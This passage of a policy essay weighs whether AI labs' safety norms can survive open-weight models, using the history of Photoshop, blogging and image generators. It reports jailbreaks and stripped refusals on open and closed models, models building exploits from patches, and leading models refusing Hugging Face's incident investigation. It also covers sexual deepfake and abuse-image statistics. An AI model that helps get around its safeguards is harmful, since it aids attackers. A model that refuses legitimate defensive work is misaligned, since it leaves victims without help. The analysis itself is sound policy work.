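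CAISI's biology results were slightly different. GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did, and it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. The two sets of questions probably differed in how alarming they were. The hacking results agree, since CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block any of the attacks they asked it to attempt.

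These results show more about the developer's effort than about how well the public was protected. A determined attacker could have removed stronger safeguards from GLM-5.2, but a refusal might have stopped someone who was only curious.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Once xAI and Google know about a jailbreak, though, they can block it for every customer.

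### Two Chinese companies hold something back

In 2026, two open-weight developers restricted a model because of its hacking ability, although the review and the refusal tests might suggest that such developers have no safety norms.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying weights. Z.ai wrote in its notes on the model that its hacking ability had developed faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had also trained it on hacking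 exercises.

The delay resembled a pre-publication check, except that Z.ai carried it out itself and no outsider could have stopped the release. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training could still offer protection once people downloaded the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

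Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer. But their finding is consistent with what the two governments' testers found for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would learn less about hacking. This makes more sense for an open model than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test dropped from 90.5% to 81%.

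The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to a bad purpose, and Moonshot wanted the model to be good at programming. Someone with the missing material could also train the model on it later. The figures are Moonshot's own, and the company had a reputation to protect when it announced the curbs amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Even so, it lowered a score that developers normally advertise, though no law or employer required it to.

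China also has safety frameworks of its own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. It covers hacking, manipulation, deception, AI that carries out AI research, and AI that copies itself, which are much the same risks that worry American labs. But the laboratory cannot make Z.ai or Moonshot act on the results. China's binding rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web.

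American rules also have a gap. The White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risk reportedly did not cover open models when The Next Web published its article. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a developer would open a model in stages and only as far as a rigorous risk assessment allowed. That would suit a developer willing to wait, but it would do little about a rival who publishes everything at once.

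### Attackers and defenders

The best argument for open models in security comes from a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. When Hugging Face's staff sought an AI model's help with the investigation, the leading American models refused because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. The refusals that made Claude Opus 4.7 look safe in SaferAI's test would have gotten in the way of victims investigating a real attack.

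Z.ai makes a broader version of this argument. It claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A test by Epoch AI in October supports him. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the fix reaches users. In the test, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders could use the same model to find flaws first, but they would still have to get the fixes to users in time.

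Defenders also don't always need open weights. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 flaws with it. Early access gives defenders a head start that publishing the weights would not, although Anthropic decides who gets it. Hugging Face's problem could also have been solved more simply if the American labs had had a quick way to verify that it was the victim.

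### Image generators and sexual deepfakes

Image generators are the nearest precedent, because the public could choose between closed and open ones almost from the start. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to selected users in April 2022. It had removed explicit pictures from the training data, and it blocked requests for sexual images and, at first, uploads of realistic faces. That August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a home graphics card. The licence forbade harmful uses, and the standard software included a filter for explicit pictures. But the filter ran on the user's computer, and people soon shared versions of the software without it.

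Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, an approach Moonshot later took with hacking. Users complained that the new model drew people badly, and within weeks the company loosened the filter. Many people had kept using version 1.5. When Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in 2024, other users uploaded copies.

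One result was a large supply of sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted to imitate particular individuals, most of them hosted on the site Civitai. About 96% of the models depicted women, and users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Some may have had innocent uses, and nobody can tell how many pictures users made with each download, but many of the models' descriptions made a sexual purpose plain.

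People have also used open models to make child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports such images, counted 20,254 AI-generated pictures on one dark-web forum in a single month in 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal.

In May 2025, under pressure from the companies that handled its card payments, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Within two months, users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported.

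Closed services were responsible for some of the worst episodes too. In January 2024 fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X, and 404 Media traced them to a group that used Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft tightened its filters. Two years later, people used xAI's Grok to undress women in photographs posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. After governments threatened action, xAI restricted the feature for everyone within weeks. So a closed model with weak rules can do damage quickly, but regulators can put pressure on the company that runs it, and the company can switch the feature off.

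Lawmakers responded mainly by punishing the people who share the pictures. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces. Britain made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in 2024 and later extended the offence to making them. South Korea, where students had circulated deepfakes of classmates and teachers, made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison.

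Some governments also acted against the tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites in 2024, and the British government announced in 2025 that it would outlaw AI tools designed to make child abuse images. These measures apply to products built for abuse, not to a general image model that someone later adapts for it.

Sexual deepfakes suit this kind of law better than careless reporting did. It is usually clear whom a picture shows and whether that person consented, and legislators of every party wanted to help the victims. The removal rule lets victims ask a platform to take a picture down even if the police never identify the culprit. But many people can see a picture in the 48 hours the platform has to remove it, and the rule doesn't help when someone makes pictures on a home computer and sends them privately.

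## What the media history predicts for AI safety norms

People have been able to download capable image and language models for only about four years, which is a short record to predict from. Desktop publishing, Photoshop, blogging and smartphone video add another three decades. Their history supports this argument:

1. Professional norms held where somebody could withhold a job, a prize or publication from people who broke them.
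2. Cheap tools moved most published work beyond the reach of anyone with that power.
3. Capable AI is spreading in the same way.
4. Lab safety norms will therefore last inside the labs and cover a shrinking share of AI use.

### Punishment and its substitutes

The claim about jobs and prizes fits the contrast between photographers and bloggers. Photographers who could lose work agreed on a rule against altering content and mostly kept it. Bloggers had no employer, and almost none adopted the codes written for them.

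The power to punish was not enough, though, because someone also had to notice the breach. Editors could discipline any reporter, yet newspapers corrected only a few per cent of the stories in which sources found factual errors. World Press Photo could ban people for staging a scene but struggled to prove that anyone had done so.

Some rules also held without punishment. Typesetting rules reached millions of people who had no employer to satisfy, because software applied them and users liked the result. Photoshop's banknote detector works even on users who object to it. So norms held where somebody could both notice a breach and withhold something from the person responsible, or where the tool applied the rule automatically.

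Newcomers sometimes copy a norm without being pressured to, but they tend to copy the easy part. Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Bloggers similarly adopted linking, which was easy and won them credibility, more widely than correcting their mistakes.

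### Counting by output, by audience and by who comes looking

How far cheap tools diluted a norm depends on what one counts. The share of work that follows a norm is the sum, over all the groups that produce it, of

share of output × compliance

In this invented example, professionals make a tenth of the work but keep most of the audience:

| | Share of output | Share of audience | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
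| Professionals | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| Newcomers | 90% | 40% | 50% |

Of all the work produced, 54.8% follows the norm (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.50). Weighted by audience, the share is 78.8% (0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.50). Both shares were 98% before the newcomers arrived.

Weighting by audience is better than weighting by output for most media harms, because a careless post misleads no one if no one reads it. The real shares are unknown, but professionals clearly kept a larger share of the audience than of the output. In the example, raising newcomers' compliance from 50% to 60% would add 9 points to the output-weighted figure, while perfect compliance among professionals would add 0.2 points.

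Neither weight works for misuse, because people who want to misuse AI can choose which model to use. Suppose 95% of AI use runs through services that block 99 of every 100 requests for help with an attack, and 5% runs through downloaded models that block none. If 1,000 would-be attackers split between the two in the same proportions as other users, about 60 would get help. If half of them picked the downloaded models because they have no filter, about 505 would. The filtered services would handle 95% of ordinary use in both cases. Few readers chose a newspaper because it skipped fact-checking, so the media history is likely to understate this problem.

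### Where AI differs from a page-layout program

By 1990 anyone with a Macintosh could do the whole job of making a page. Few organisations can train a leading AI model, although running one that somebody else trained has become cheap. Unlike blogging, AI therefore still has a point of control, when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights.

Running a model well also costs money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, argues that open weights replace a lab's fees with spending on computers, engineering and checking. A cheap model that reports many flaws that don't exist can cost more overall, because somebody has to check each report. But these costs are modest for a determined attacker. One run of the simulated network attack used by AISI cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude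 models it roughly matched. In *a year to fix security* (September 2026), the software engineer jyn cited a test in which GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, ran at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on a $6,000 graphics card.

A second difference is that an AI safeguard sits in the tool. A newspaper had to teach its rules to every reporter, but a lab can train a model once and have its refusals apply to every customer. That could make lab norms stronger than newsroom norms. The advantage disappears when people have the weights and can change them, just as GIMP's users could have removed a banknote detector. jyn describes a modified version of GLM-5.3-flash that, according to its makers, refuses none of the 320 harmful requests in a test.

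Removable safeguards can still stop people who are merely curious. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions mathematically, weighing this benefit against the trouble that refusals cause legitimate users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that hosting sites put a significant obstacle in front of many casual wrongdoers when they take a model down, even though copies survive elsewhere.

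Developers cannot recall or repair released copies of an open model, and companies that build products on the model inherit its weaknesses. The media had milder versions of this problem. A newspaper could not recall yesterday's edition, and Facebook spent a day removing copies of the Christchurch attack video, but a printed error or a video could not carry out new tasks for whoever kept it.

The last difference favours defenders, because AI that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them. Photoshop also helped defenders a little, since World Press Photo's analysts used it to catch alterations, but it could not undo a forgery that had already fooled people.

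### When one act is enough

Averages matter little where a single act could do enormous damage. If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given period, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each actor has a 1% chance (*p*) of causing the worst case, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% with five actors and 86.6% with 200. If the five most careful of the 200 cut their own risk tenfold, the total would fall only to 86.0%. If all 200 did so, it would fall to 18%. Norms that only the leaders follow therefore barely reduce the risk of the worst case once enough others have the same ability.

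The actors are not really independent. If all 200 attack through the same flaw, one repair stops them all, so the true figure is lower than 87%. The formula also does not specify who the actors are. They are the few developers that hold such a model until one of them releases it, and then they are everyone who can run it, so one developer's decision can greatly increase *N*.

That decision can go wrong even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each take a step alone and who each estimate its value to everyone. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. If the step is harmful, a single agent who overestimates its value enough to think it good will take it. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed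 with a standard deviation of 1. One agent then has a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one. The chance that at least one agent does is 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

In one of their examples, several media outlets know the name of an uncharged murder suspect, and the name becomes public as soon as one of them prints it. In another, the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which all the governments that knew it had kept secret.

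Agents who understand the problem can correct for it by requiring more than a favourable estimate before acting. In the simplest version of the model, when four agents could act, each should act only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They can also hand the decision to an institution. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information useful to makers of biological weapons. Newspaper editors played a similar role for reporters who were too sure of a story.

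*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who ignored the consensus have often been right, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that a rule of conformity might not have done more good than harm across history. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly apply the curse to all kinds of agents.

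Publishing weights seems to be one of the cases where the unilateralist's curse matters most, because nobody can undo a release and developers have commercial reasons to release in addition to any honest misjudgment. But the curse does not imply that a particular release is harmful. If a release is beneficial, having many developers makes it more likely that one of them will correctly decide to go ahead. Hugging Face's investigators needed an open model during a real break-in, so the disagreement about the value of open weights is serious.

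### What a delay is worth

Leading labs cannot stop an ability from spreading by holding it back, but they can delay the spread until open models catch up. The delay is useful if defenders can prepare in that time. If open models lag by six months, a software company that takes four months to find and repair its flaws will finish two months early, while one that takes nine months will be exposed for three.

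Commey treats both times as random. If the defenders take *D* months on average to put protection in place and the attackers take *A* months on average to obtain an equivalent model, the chance that the defenders finish first is

*A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

When *A* is six months, defenders have a 75% chance of succeeding if they average two months and a 33% chance if they average a year. In one of Commey's own examples, the defenders average two years and the attackers three months, so the defenders succeed one time in nine, however long the lab holds the model back.

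In the formula, Commey assumes for convenience that an equivalent model is equally likely to appear on any day. Even without that assumption, withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get one, and a foreign intelligence service may have more ways than a hospital. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, permanent control came out best in 32.3% of combinations, so the ranking depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

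There is some evidence about how fast defenders work. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Firefox benefited from the programme. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed 423 security bugs that April, against roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. One release contained 271 of the fixes. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla had previously aimed only to make attacks so expensive that hardly anyone could afford them, according to its post *The zero-days are numbered*.

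Volunteer projects did much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97 of the flaws, or 6%, according to figures from its dashboard relayed by Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not design repairs fast enough. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

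The 6% comes from the programme's second month, so more fixes have probably followed. But the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought something was "fishy" about the figures and criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repaired. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. It did the same with eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows. Epoch AI later got similar results from an open model. Mozilla used to keep detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who were slow to update. In May 2026 it broke with that practice because other software makers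 urgently needed to learn from its experience, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

Firefox can send a repair to its users over the internet, but jyn points out that many critical systems need a technician on site or a carefully staged installation, and that a repaired copy of Linux doesn't help a power grid running Windows Server 2012. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from an AI policy think tank, argues that defenders cannot keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automating their work. It cites a British government estimate that AI's hacking ability now doubles every four months instead of every eight. At that rate, open models seven months behind the leaders have less than a third of their ability, compared with more than half at the older rate. Faster doubling therefore increases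 defenders' advantage in ability during a seven-month lag without giving them more time to use it.

The delay can also fail early. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Anthropic still says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the restricted release gave defenders time. That seems to be true for Firefox, but in May it was not yet true for most of the 281 projects.

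### Two arguments for using the delay

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called adaptation a crucial complement to controls on what models can do. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, built a strategy around the lag between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. She separates two things a government might try to control. One is the most advanced model in the world at any time, which takes a vast and visible computing cluster to train. The other is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which gets cheaper every year after somebody first achieves it. She compares controlling the second to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

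Toner therefore wants to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and companies can lengthen it by modestly delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability, or by testing models early enough to anticipate the ability. She wants them to use the time for things like training the operators of power and water systems and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics.

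Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar policy from a calmer view of AI. They call it a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects its transformative effects to unfold over decades and says of catastrophic risks that "we're on track". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting models is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, which would fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society.

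Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws at superhuman speed for years, and anyone can download one, yet they are now used mainly by defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner rejects attempts to restrict access to models indefinitely, while Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run but doubt they can gain more than a few months. They differ more about the pace of danger. Toner says she would not like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she excludes AI that escapes human control from her argument. When Narayanan speaks of decades, he means the time businesses take to reorganise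 around a technology. He and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for that, so the slow spread of AI through the economy does little to reduce concern about misuse.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. The same objection applies to any prediction drawn from Photoshop. It is weaker against resilience as a policy, because Kapoor and Narayanan's website, AI as Normal Technology, presents resilience as a way to respond to effects that nobody can foresee.

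The media history does give some idea of how long institutions take to adapt.

| Change | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop goes on sale, 1990 | American press photographers' association bans altering the content of news pictures, 1991 | 1 year |
| Photoshop goes on sale, 1990 | World Press Photo requires camera files from all late-round entrants, 2014 | 24 years |
| *Journal of Cell Biology* accepts electronic manuscripts, December 2001 | The journal starts screening images in every accepted paper, 2002 | About a year or less |
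| First iPhone that records video, 2009 | Online News Association publishes standards for eyewitness footage, 2016 | 7 years |

The photographers' association took a year to write a rule, and World Press Photo took 24 years to start checking every late-round entry against the camera's file. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which decided what it published and had an editor who wanted to check, began much sooner. Even a one-year response would have been too late for a lag of four to seven months, and the responses that took 7 and 24 years would have been far too late. But these institutions had no deadline, and the Firefox case shows that a well-staffed organisation in a hurry can do a year's work in a month.

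### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have predicted the collapse of professional standards before. In *Photographs that lie* (1989), the journalist J. D. Lasica asked people in the trade what computers would do to photography. Ten years later, the war photographer Philip Jones Griffiths said his was probably "the last generation that will accept the integrity of the photograph" (quoted in Campbell).

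| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held digital cameras within a decade | Lasica | Right. Several were on sale by the mid-1990s |
| The abilities of machines costing $300,000 to $2 million will reach owners of an $8,000 computer | Lasica | Right. Photoshop went on sale in 1990 |
| Clark Gable in a new show within ten years | John Goodell, computer graphics consultant | Too early. A *Star Wars* film gave the late Peter Cushing a substantial new role in 2016 |
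| Photographs may stop being a record of fact in three or four years | George Wedding, *Sacramento Bee* | Wrong |
| The 1980s will be the last decade in which photographs are evidence of anything | Lasica | Wrong |
| The generation of 1999 will be the last to accept the photograph's integrity | Griffiths | Wrong for at least 20 years, and now much more plausible |

Forecasters predicted the equipment well but predicted the loss of trust far too early. Nancy Tobin, an art director in New Jersey, feared that digital cameras would leave no original to compare a picture with. Instead, the camera's file came to serve as the original, and contests and editors learned to ask for it. Lasica's article also noted that standards had been tightening and that most newspapers banned retouching. That trend continued, and the forecasters who expected collapse gave it too little weight.

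They also worried about the wrong frauds. Goodell imagined terrorists broadcasting a false bulletin read by a synthetic Dan Rather, but the scandal that damaged Rather in 2004 involved photocopied memos.

Campbell contrasts Griffiths's remark with the 1.8 billion images that people were uploading every day by 2014, and takes the number as a sign that they still valued pictures. But it is weak evidence that they trusted news pictures taken by strangers. The stronger evidence against Griffiths is that video from a teenager's phone helped to convict a police officer in 2021. Since then, generators have produced scientific images that experienced reviewers cannot tell from real ones, so Griffiths may prove to have been right, but about a generation early.

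These two sources suggest discounting any claim that cheap AI will soon make lab norms meaningless, though two is a small sample and people remember dramatic forecasts more readily than dull ones. This is limited reassurance, because average trust in photographs could erode slowly while institutions adjusted, whereas a single catastrophe would be enough to prove a forecast of catastrophic misuse right.

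### Predictions that could prove false

If the argument is sound, the following predictions should hold until the end of 2027. Nobody can count what people do with models on their own machines, so most of the predictions use something visible as a stand-in for coverage.

| Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test every flagship model for dangerous abilities before release and publish results | One of them releases a flagship model without a published assessment |
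| No frontier lab stops training for three months or more on safety grounds unless a law or a joint agreement requires it | One does |
| An open model matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at hacking by September 2027, as jyn expects | None has matched it by then |
| Some developer publishes weights for a model better at hacking than GLM-5.3 with neither a holding period nor filtered training data | Every such developer delays or filters |
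| Within a month of each leading open model's release, somebody publishes a version that does not refuse | A leading model's refusals survive for three months |
| Fewer than half of new open model families meet all four of the testing standards that Paskov and colleagues proposed | Half or more do |
| Fewer than half of the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects in the first half of 2027 have a fix six months later | Half or more do |

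The prediction about people stripping refusals from models is the most likely to hold, since they already do this routinely. The prediction about testing by the three leading labs is also fairly likely to hold, because tests cost them little and the law now requires much of the reporting.

The prediction about the four testing standards could easily fail, because OpenAI has shown that a developer can train a deliberately harmful copy of its model before publishing the weights, and only a handful of companies make the leading open models. If those companies all adopted the practice, a lab norm would have spread to newcomers faster than any ethical norm spread among bloggers.

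The prediction about software fixes matters most for policy. If volunteer projects begin to repair most flaws within six months, the leading labs' restraint will have gained enough time to be worthwhile, even as their norms cover less and less of what people do with AI.
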